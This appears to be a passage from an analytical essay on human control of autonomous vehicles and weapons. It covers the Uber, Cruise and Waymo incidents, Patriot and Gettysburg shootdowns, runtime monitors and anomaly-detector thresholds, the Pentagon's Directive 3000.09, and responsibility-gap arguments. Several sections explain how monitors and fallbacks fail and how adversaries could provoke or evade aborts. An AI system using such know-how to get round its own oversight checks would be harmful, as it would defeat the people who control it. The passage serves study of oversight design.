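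The city described more disruption that evening than Waymo did. Its dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and in at least one case emergency staff were on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told its regulator of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo later said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves. Both accounts can be true, because a stalled car can delay a fire crew for a long time even if the crew never moves it.

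Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right. An employee looking at any one junction could probably have given the correct answer within seconds. But Waymo kept accepting passengers for most of an hour while its cars were sending more requests than its staff could answer.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Cars in a marked area need not contact remote assistance at a dark traffic light, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company therefore addressed the shortage of remote staff by having cars ask for help less often. This will probably work at ordinary junctions, but police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions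 in December, and a car that no longer asks for help there has to recognise the officer by itself.

### Who could have foreseen it, and who could have stopped it

Most of these divergences were of a familiar kind:

| Case | Signs that people could have foreseen it | Who could have stopped it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A procedure already existed for aircraft with broken IFF | The battery's crew, by waiting during the minute they had |
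| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic fire was a normal function of the battery | The operator, before selecting "ready" |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The jets were returning to their own carrier | The captain, or a sailor who objected, in the last few minutes |
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers | The operator, with two to four seconds to begin responding |
| Cruise, 2023 | Disputed for the first impact, much clearer for the dragging | Nobody once the car had stopped, because it set off again at once |
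| Waymo, 2025 | Smaller power cuts had led to the same requests | Managers, from about 5 p.m. at the latest |

The shootings support the mental-model view. Each crew had a working weapon and a clear goal but acted on a false belief about the aircraft or the battery. Tempe fits that view less well. The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash, so she apparently understood the car well enough. But she was not looking at the road, so she had no current information about it. Leveson's four conditions cover this case because they require a way to observe the process as well as a model of it. At the dark junctions in San Francisco, there could have been too few remote staff even if they had understood each case perfectly.

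Limits set in advance look fairly effective across these cases. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have kept the Tornado from matching them, and Volvo's braking system needed no supervisor. But limits on place and speed did little for the pedestrians. Uber's car was on a mapped route and within the speed limit, and Cruise's dragged a woman at less than 8 mph. A rule against moving after a collision until somebody had checked would have helped her. Engineers could have written that rule without foreseeing the Nissan's involvement, but they would have had to think about what might be under the car.

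These cases pose the most difficulty for the view that a human must be able to intervene. Someone could have prevented the Tornado shooting, the Gettysburg shooting and the death in Tempe, but in each case no one did. Cruise's remote staff lacked the time to intervene, and Waymo's could not keep up. Supporters can fairly reply that their view requires only that people be in a position to intervene, not that they do so. They can also point out that a person with a button would have had to act very quickly to help the woman under the Cruise car, which is a reason to build cars that wait for a person to respond. But a state that adopts the view has to provide enough alert operators and give them time to act, which costs much more than an abort button alone.

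The idea of tracking human reasons best explains the Cruise crash. People want a car to leave the road after a minor collision so that it does not cause another one. The Cruise car followed the rule of leaving the road but did not respond to the reason for it, which is to keep people from harm. On this view, the car was already outside meaningful human control on every earlier trip where nothing went wrong. The recall of 950 vehicles similarly treated the fault as present in cars that had not crashed.

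The Gettysburg case is harder to assess by the tracking condition. The missiles carried out the captain's immediate intention to destroy the objects approaching the ship, but they did not serve the captain's wider aim of protecting the carrier group. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of immediate and distant reasons can describe this mismatch, but the weapon's responsiveness had no defect that an engineer could fix, unless the weapon should have rejected the order.

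Tracing, the requirement that some person understand both the system and their own responsibility for it, fits the Tornado case better. The people who wrote the route for returning aircraft had not accounted for the location of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. The airmen did not know that their IFF was broken, and the battery's crew did not know which friendly aircraft were nearby. Nobody had all these facts, and putting them together would probably have saved the aircraft.

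### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators study failures, so their reports provide little evidence of how often supervision succeeds. Suppose operators face 100 dangerous divergences and catch 95 of them. Only the other five lead to accidents and are investigated, so the human fails in every report. The reports would look the same if operators had faced ten divergences and caught five. Accident reports can show how supervision fails, but estimating how often it fails requires other data.

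Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars while they were driving themselves between September 2016 and the death in Tempe. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and steered into a parked car. This was arguably a successful rescue, and it would not have been listed if the parked car had not been there.

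The third aircraft that Gettysburg's crew targeted is a similar case. Somebody held fire, for whatever reason, and the public knows about it because investigators were already examining the other two. Investigators could learn more about good supervision from such near misses than from the accidents, especially if they asked the people involved what made them stop.

Waymo's figures, unusually, give some idea of the total. California's regulator defines a reportable stop as one lasting at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. But Waymo notes that nobody can be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The 1,593 stops may therefore include some cars that would have managed alone as well as those that needed help.

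Some facts are also lost before investigators can record them. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that the law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out for the company, with access to more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. Fortune (2024) reports that the lawyers still could not establish exactly what the remote staff had seen that night. According to notes a Cruise employee had taken earlier, one remote operator described seeing the woman on the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. The company had cut its workforce by the time the lawyers learned of these accounts. One of the two operators declined an interview and the other did not reply.

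A report's reliability also depends on who writes it. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates, and its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The US Navy investigated its own ship. Cruise paid for both reports on its crash, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company in the most favourable light. He still relies on them, but mainly for measurements and admissions that reflect badly on Cruise, which are the parts least likely to be slanted.

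Hindsight is harder to correct for. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, because they can see which of many details turned out to matter. One protection is to judge foreseeability only by what people said or did before the accident. By that standard, the Uber crash was foreseeable, because the company's training already covered jaywalkers, and so was the Tornado shootdown, because there was already a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF. Waymo had seen its cars request help during smaller power cuts, but that did not show how large a power cut its staff could handle. The "insane hypothetical" remark at Cruise proves little either way, because it was made after the crash by people with a reason to call the event unforeseeable.

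The same caution applies to claims about what would have prevented an accident. The British board was probably right that the Patriot crew could have saved the Tornado by waiting. But a rule to wait would also apply when the symbol on the screen represents a real anti-radiation missile, and a crew that waits then may not survive. To choose a better rule, an army would need to know how often the symbol is a false alarm and how long a crew can safely delay. It cannot learn either from a single accident in which waiting would have been safe.

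## Whether a system can recognise unanticipated conditions and stop

The radar operator would need less foresight if the munition could detect that its 14:00 instruction no longer fitted the situation, and then stop or request help. Engineers can build checks that measure whether conditions have changed, or checks such as timers that end the mission regardless. All of them need a fallback, such as aborting, waiting or asking a human.

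### Checking conditions that somebody wrote down

Designers can specify the conditions in which they expect a system to work, such as wind below 15 metres per second or a position error under 20 metres. A separate program, called a runtime monitor, compares sensor readings with those conditions many times a second. If a reading falls outside its bounds, the monitor overrides the main software and starts the fallback.

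The monitor can be short and simple, so engineers can check it much more thoroughly than image-recognition software. It can prevent a strike outside the permitted area even if it cannot tell a radar from a bus. But it covers only conditions that somebody thought of and that a sensor can measure, so the radar munition's monitor cannot check whether patients are nearby.

A substitute condition sometimes works. The rule that the munition may strike only within 50 metres of a radar's photographed position would block both the strike beside the clinic and the one on the weather station, even if nobody had thought of clinics or weather radars. But it would also protect a radar that its crew had towed to another empty field, and a crew that learned of the rule would only have to move the radar 60 metres to evade a strike. A condition broad enough to catch many unforeseen events will usually block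 many legitimate strikes too.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

An anomaly detector measures how much a new input differs from the data used to train the system, so it doesn't need a list of conditions. In one common design, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. The designers record the average and usual spread of each number across the training images. In flight, the detector calculates how far a new image's numbers are from those averages, relative to the usual spread, and combines the distances into a single score. If the training images all showed radars in fields, a radar beside a building such as a clinic might score high even if nobody had listed clinics as a condition.

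A cheaper method is to use the classifier's own confidence and start the fallback when it drops below, say, 90%. This works poorly for unfamiliar objects. Many classifiers give each category a raw score and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If "military radar" scores 6 and "lorry" scores 1, the usual formula gives

e^6 / (e^6 + e^1) ≈ 99.3%

for the radar. The formula only compares the two categories with each other, so an object that is neither can still get 99.3%. This helps to explain how the image-recognition systems Scharre described could be more than 99.6% confident that wavy lines were animals.

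With either method, somebody must choose the threshold at which the fallback starts. Take an invented detector whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar scenes score 0 on average and unfamiliar ones score 2. Over many flights, the munitions encounter 1,000 scenes, ten of them unfamiliar:

| Threshold | False alarms among 990 familiar scenes | Missed among ten unfamiliar scenes |
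|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 356 (36%) | 0.5 (5%) |
| 1 | 157 (16%) | 1.6 (16%) |
| 2 | 23 (2%) | 5 (50%) |
| 3 | 1 (0.1%) | 8.4 (84%) |

At a threshold of 1, the detector catches most of the unfamiliar scenes, but only about one alarm in twenty is genuine. Raising the threshold to 3 leaves almost no false alarms, but the detector then misses most of the unfamiliar scenes. A better detector would separate the two curves further, but as long as they overlap, adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

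The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. An unfamiliar scene is e^(2*t* − 2) times as likely as a familiar one to produce a score of *t*, but familiar scenes are 99 times as common. The total expected cost is therefore lowest at

*t* = 1 + ½ ln(99 × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The best threshold is 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 3.3 if the two are equally bad. An engineer who sets the threshold therefore decides how many abandoned attacks are worth accepting to avoid one wrongful strike, perhaps without consulting a commander or a lawyer.

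False alarms also accumulate. If a munition examines 50 scenes per flight at a threshold of 2, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 68%. Designers can reduce that chance by requiring an alarm to persist before the system reacts, but this delays the reaction. Uber's engineers added a one-second pause for a similar reason, and in the Tempe crash it used up most of the time left to brake.

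The numbers in the right-hand column are much harder to measure than those in the middle. Testers can count false alarms on ordinary flights, but to count misses they have to collect unfamiliar scenes, and they will naturally collect the kinds they can think of. Some changes may also produce no unusual input. The weather radar's signal is what the munition is built to find, so a detector that examines only the signal would score it as familiar.

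### Stopping without recognising anything

A timer that ends the search at 16:00 needs no information about the ground. A cut-off at the edge of the search area needs only the munition's position, but an enemy can distort that reading by transmitting false satellite-navigation signals. Designers can add inertial sensors, which estimate position from the munition's own movements, and program the munition to start the fallback if the satellite and inertial estimates disagree.

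Self-deactivation is most dependable when it happens by default. A dead battery or a crashed computer will disarm a fuse that stays armed only while it receives a steady signal from the monitor. A fuse that stays armed until it receives a "disarm" command relies on a computer that may have already failed.

A request for human input passes the unfamiliar case to someone who may know more than the machine can detect. This fallback suits a loitering munition, which can circle while it waits, though it burns some fuel. An interceptor defending a ship has only seconds to act, which leaves little time for a person to respond.

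Too many requests can make the operator's answers worthless. At a threshold of 1, the invented detector would send about 165 requests per 1,000 scenes, about 157 of them false alarms. An operator might soon approve them all by habit. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) quote an American delegation telling the Geneva experts that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

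### The American rule: terminate or ask

The United States has made this kind of fallback official policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons will, among other things, complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

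Firlej and Taeihagh, writing about the 2012 version of the directive, point out that most of it concerns human judgement at the design stage, but that this rule extends that judgement into the operation itself. They call the rule a classic reference to direct control. That is true when an operator answers a request, but a munition that terminates an attack by itself is carrying out another pre-set instruction.

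The directive's definitions cover many kinds of surprise. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition, quoted in FAS's *weapons autonomy*, covered only force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that human operators did not intend to target. The 2023 definition also counts targets that commanders did not intend, and it can include a shot that misses. A "failure" can result from jamming, decoys or "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as from malfunctions.

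Destroying the weather station would clearly be an unintended engagement. The strike beside the clinic would also be unintended if the harm to patients exceeded what the law or the commander's intent allowed, and it could count as a failure even if every component worked. Striking the radars after the ceasefire is a less clear case, because at 14:00 the commander did intend to destroy them, and the definition does not specify whose intention counts or at what time.

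These definitions are easier for an investigator to apply than for the munition. The munition can measure whether it is inside the area and within its two hours, but not whether a strike would still be consistent with the commander's intentions. It would satisfy every constraint it could check and continue towards the clinic. The directive also requires AI-enabled weapons to be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", but does not explain how a machine should detect a consequence that nobody specified in advance.

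The directive also implies that a threshold must be set somewhere. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, and rules out achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". With the invented detector, the Pentagon will not choose a threshold of 0.36 if it makes the weapon useless.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. Two of the three are the same both times. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review. A weapon needs a new review if its intended environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This lets the Pentagon respond to changes it notices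 between wars, which is a much slower process than recognising a change within a minute.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). On 24 July, Tan (2026) was still arguing over what the update should do, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

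The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. For a munition, that could mean hitting radars in conditions nobody tested, or reliably recognising such conditions and aborting. The memorandum's definition of controllability fits fallback better, since it requires the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

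A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update might weaken testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a different concern, that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. This is partly right, because the 2023 text requires rigorous testing of weapons that use AI but leaves the methods to several Pentagon offices.

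*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Including this software would also matter for runtime checks. If software at headquarters picks a target from old photographs and sends the coordinates to a missile, a monitor on the missile can confirm that the missile is flying to those coordinates but not that the target is still a military site.

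### What clean tests show

Suppose a munition completes *n* independent test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests have not made implausible, which is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean flights, the bound is about 1%. A munition that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. Testers would need about 30,000 clean flights to support a failure rate below one in 10,000. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

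At a 1% failure rate, an army that flew 2,000 missions should expect 20 failures. The 1% bound assumes independent trials, but 300 flights over the same three radars in the same field are largely repeats of one trial.

More seriously, the bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the tests. A munition might never fail over open fields but strike half the time when it should spare a clinic. If all 300 test flights take place over fields, it will pass every one, and the testers will learn nothing about how it behaves near clinics. If one flight in a hundred includes a clinic, the munition will face only three, and it has a one in eight chance of passing all of them. Testing 20 kinds of scene to the same 1% standard would take 6,000 flights, and the munition might still encounter an untested kind in war.

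Testers can run thousands of trials in a simulator, but the results are useful only if the simulation reproduces whatever confuses the real sensor. They can also check the fallback directly by jamming the link, falsifying the satellite signal or covering the camera. The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, an analysis of unanticipated behaviour and new tests after software changes. Before fielding, officials must also verify that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Reprogramming the weapon after it mistakenly attacks a clinic can only prevent later attacks of the same kind.

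Because no test programme covers everything, the directive also requires monitoring in service for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon. It is uncertain how well the Pentagon does this. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked officials responsible for ten military AI projects about guidelines that encourage monitoring. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects, and included some at an early stage and some that were not weapons. Even 300 tests without a failure are weak evidence about a weapon in its third year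 of service if nobody is checking whether it still operates in the conditions they covered.

### When the fallback causes the trouble

A fallback is itself set in advance, so it can also fail to fit events. The Cruise car pulled over when it should have stayed still, and Waymo's cars blocked roads by waiting. A munition that aborts has to come down somewhere with its warhead, and ditching in the nearest field is sensible only if nobody is there. An interceptor that stops because an incoming missile looks unfamiliar may leave a ship undefended. No single action is safe everywhere, and choosing between several requires the machine to recognise its surroundings, which it has just failed to do.

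Jamming blocks requests for help. If the munition continues when nobody answers, the request has no effect, but if it aborts, an adversary can defeat it with just a jammer. The directive favours aborting, because it requires a system that cannot keep to its operators' intentions to get new input before continuing. But this rule applies only once a check has found a problem. A jammed munition whose checks all pass can continue its search, even though the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure.

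An enemy can also trigger aborts on purpose, for example by parking radars beside buildings that look like clinics or spreading patterned sheets on the ground to raise the anomaly score. Peacetime tests would then not predict the false-alarm rate, because the enemy would be choosing the scenes. Gallego warns of the opposite manipulation: adversaries could deliberately provoke friendly fire or civilian harm, since an incident might lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflight. Lowering the abort threshold guards against provoked strikes but makes aborts easier to provoke, and raising it does the reverse. Keeping the threshold secret would help only until the enemy had watched enough flights to guess it.

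The munition cannot recognise the ceasefire. At 15:31, after the ceasefire begins, it receives the same signals from military radars in open fields as it did at 15:29. Every declared condition still holds, the scene is as familiar as any in the training data, and the classifier correctly identifies the radars with high confidence. A more sensitive detector would not help, because the ceasefire does not appear in the munition's record and Li and colleagues proved that any monitor must return the same verdict for identical records.

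An expiring permission can deal with this without the munition having to recognise the ceasefire. The operator sends a coded message every ten minutes to renew the munition's permission to attack, and the munition ditches if no renewal arrives. When the ceasefire begins, the operator stops sending. The munition comes down by 15:40 at the latest, even if the enemy is jamming the link, because it needs no message to stop. This works only if a person, rather than automatic software, decides each time whether to renew.

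An enemy could end the search early by jamming the link, as it could under the rule to ditch ten minutes after losing contact. An army could reduce the effect of brief jamming by lengthening the renewal interval to an hour, but a munition renewed at 15:29 could then keep attacking until its time limit at 16:00, half an hour after the ceasefire.

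## Who is responsible for harm that nobody anticipated

Suppose every check misses the weather radar. A technician switches it on at 15:10, and two minutes later the munition destroys the station and kills the technician. People demand human control over weapons partly so that someone will be held responsible for a death like this. But the operator did not choose the station as a target and may not have known it existed.

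How much blame anyone deserves depends on what they could have known, so the case needs two versions. In the foreseeable version, the weapon's handbook lists this make of weather radar as matching the target profile, and a map on the operator's desk marks the station. The operator checked neither. In the unforeseeable version, the technician installed a second-hand transmitter that morning. No map or register shows it, and nobody had any reason to expect it to match the target profile.

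### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines leave nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour from the manufacturer's specification. If it behaves as specified, the operator answers for the results. If it doesn't, the manufacturer does.
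3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible, and nobody else had more control.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the manufacturer cannot remove them all in advance. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

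Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stricter conclusion about war. He imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons:

1. In a just war, somebody must be able to answer for the deaths. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers of this danger, or if the machine made choices that they could neither predict nor control.
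3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own targets, because the commander's orders influenced its actions without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

An army could still blame the commander, but Sparrow thinks this would risk a grave injustice to the commander.

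The radar munition does not learn and has no aims of its own. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that people cannot always predict what it will hit, using it may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire is responsible for shells that land off target. By Sparrow's argument, the commander is therefore responsible for the harm to the weather station.

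Matthias's first premise has consequences beyond machines that learn. He also describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, he says, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. The vehicle does not learn, but the technician lacks information and time, as the radar operator does in the unforeseeable version. The two philosophers therefore seem to differ over whether responsibility requires control over the particular outcome or only over the decision to risk it.

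### Known risks of unknown events

Most replies to the argument take the second option. Someone who launches a munition that will operate for two hours knows that something might go wrong, even if they can't say what. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, accepts that learning weapons are less predictable but denies that this creates a gap in moral responsibility, even if it creates a legal one.

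Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their officers' control but too immature to be responsible themselves. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use this comparison against him, replying that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings the children carried out. They consider it negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it.

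They accept that sometimes nobody may be to blame. They argue that every engineered system has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have given its costs and benefits. If a bridge with a 5-ton limit collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood that people should expect only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

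A weapon could kill some civilians even if regulators, engineers and commanders had all done what they should. Simpson and Müller accept this if the weapon exposes civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

In the foreseeable version, the operator who ignored the handbook is to blame. The unforeseeable version resembles the flood if the weapon meets both conditions. It is hard to establish that it does, because no army has records of second-hand transmitters in war zones comparable to the river records engineers use to estimate a 300-year flood.

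*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) goes further and denies that responsibility gaps exist. It argues that either the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame, or somebody is indirectly to blame for an earlier decision, as a drunk driver is for drinking. This describes the two versions well. But Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the people they kill. An army that destroys one unregistered weather station may have been unlucky. If it destroys one every month and keeps launching, the later deaths are no longer accidents in the same sense, because the commanders now know the risk.

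People are also responsible for the consequences of refusing to use a weapon. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander may have "dirty hands" after rejecting an AI system that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm. This matters only if the system would have reduced that harm, so the argument again depends on Simpson and Müller's first condition.

### Accepting blame in advance

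The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard try to close the gap differently. They agree that it would be unfair to impose responsibility on people for effects they could not foresee, but argue that people can volunteer for it. In what they call a "moral gambit", someone who knows that a weapon may behave unpredictably uses it anyway, hopes that nothing goes wrong, and accepts responsibility if something does. Nobody may order a person to take the gambit, and it cannot simply come with a job.

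Taddeo and Blanchard would permit this only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones the person gambles with other people's lives. However, they classify a weapon by the purpose of its use, so a system used only to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal. The radar munition might therefore qualify, even though it killed the technician. They also require armed forces to minimize the risk of unintended deaths, which would rule out many launches near people.

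It is also doubtful that volunteering makes blame appropriate. A person who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an officer who takes the gambit might owe the technician's family an explanation and an apology, and perhaps have to give up their career. But if the officer took every reasonable precaution, it still seems wrong to call them guilty of the death.

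### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is made to take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation that built it, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

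Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber after the death in Tempe. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case is not a pure example of harm that nobody anticipated, because an attentive person could have braked in time. But Uber had removed safeguards that might have made up for the operator's inattention.

A rule that somebody must be able to intervene can create a crumple zone if the army gives the operator an abort button and little else. An operator with forty munitions to watch and twenty seconds of video has formal authority to abort but is unlikely to succeed. An inquiry that attributes the technician's death to "failure to abort" blames the last person who could have acted and overlooks the people who made success unlikely. A fairer inquiry would first establish whether a competent, attentive person in the operator's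 position would probably have prevented the strike. In the version of the case where the harm was foreseeable, it should also establish whether the operator had time to read the handbook.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

Courts judge a decision to attack on the information reasonably available at the time. Britain and several other states said so when they joined Additional Protocol I. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied a similar idea to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. The tribunal cleared him of that charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him.

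The standard covers both what attackers knew and what they could reasonably have found out. The operator failed to meet this standard in the foreseeable version, because the map was on the desk, but met it in the unforeseeable version, even though a civilian died.

Failing to take a precaution is not necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians or civilian objects, and its Article 30 generally requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that in the *Katanga* case the court read this as excluding recklessness, even where a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. In the foreseeable version, the result depends on what was in the operator's mind:

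- An operator who never opened the handbook was careless, which is not enough.
- An operator who knew about the match, and launched in the hope that the weather radar would stay off, was reckless. On the court's reading, that is not enough either.
- An operator who knew that the radar came on every day at 15:10, and that the munition would then attack it, was practically certain of the result. A court could treat that as intent.

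In the unforeseeable version, nobody had the necessary knowledge at launch.

Additional Protocol I is broader in one respect, since the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a "wilful" attack on civilians under the Protocol can include a reckless one. But as Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out, the Protocol's crimes require death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute's require only the forbidden conduct. If the weather station had been empty, the reckless operator would probably not have been liable under either treaty.

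Many operators would escape liability even under a recklessness standard. The legal scholar Marta Bo argues, in an article that the Asser Institute summarises, that lower forms of intent could still be insufficient in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because automation changes the conditions in which people think. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which an operator who trusts the munition's label may not have. However, in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Bo disputes the claim that there will always be gaps in accountability for mistakes in war.

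The operator's knowledge can also change during the flight. In another article, described by the Asser Institute, Bo asks whether it is a war crime to fail to stop a weapon that was programmed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians. If the radar operator recognises the white dome with forty seconds left, they know what will happen, even if nobody could have foreseen it at launch. But it is unsettled whether doing nothing at that point amounts to committing the crime. According to Opinio Juris, liability for inaction seems to be limited to crimes defined by their results, so it fits the Protocol better than the Rome Statute.

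A state can punish carelessness under its own military law. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said the strike was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The Rome Statute applies it to commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, so the doctrine might seem to fill the gap in responsibility for harm that nobody anticipated.

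Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition cannot commit one. An operator who merely neglected to read the handbook has committed no war crime for which the commander could share responsibility. The doctrine does not apply in the unforeseeable version of the case. It would apply in the foreseeable version if the operator knew that the strike would hit the station and the commander ignored warnings that the operator launched such attacks.

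States are easier to hold responsible. In general, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Nobody has to prove that a particular person was at fault unless the obligation itself requires fault. Additional Protocol I also makes each side responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where appropriate. *Retaining Human Responsibility*, a 2022 report from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that policy debates have given little attention to how people would be held accountable in practice for violations involving autonomous weapons.

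In the foreseeable version, the state is responsible for failing to take feasible precautions, even if the operator, the planner and whoever wrote the handbook each made only a small mistake. In the unforeseeable version, the state's responsibility depends on whether attacking a civilian object through an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the law, which is disputed. If it does, the state must make amends even though no one was at fault; otherwise, it owes nothing.

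Governments can compensate the victims of a strike without establishing who controlled it or who was responsible for the harm. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had confused its location with that of a Yugoslav arms agency. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay China $28 million for the building.

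### Control over the weapon's whole life

Some military scholars think it is a mistake to look for control mainly in the person who launches the weapon. In a 2018 article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives the coordinates before take-off, flies to the release area and presses a switch when the computer indicates the best moment. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment. Other people have already identified the compound, estimated the civilian harm and chosen the bomb.

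If control must lie with the operator, this ordinary mission with a crewed aircraft might lack meaningful human control. Ekelhof concludes that armed forces distribute control across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, and that it is better to ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions.

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, extends this to the weapon's designers. She imagines a drone that finds enemy forces in a vehicle on a remote road and requests permission from its operators to strike before the vehicle reaches houses fifteen seconds away. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six civilians. An inquiry into the operator's last three seconds would miss the developers who set the limits of the drone's behaviour and the planner who authorised it to strike by itself in remote areas.

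The case for this life-cycle view is strong when the danger is foreseeable. The engineer could narrow the target profile, the tester could test it against civilian radars, and the planner could exclude the weather station from the search area. Each has days or months to think, whereas the operator has forty seconds. If each of the three misses the danger 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it about 6% of the time (0.4³).

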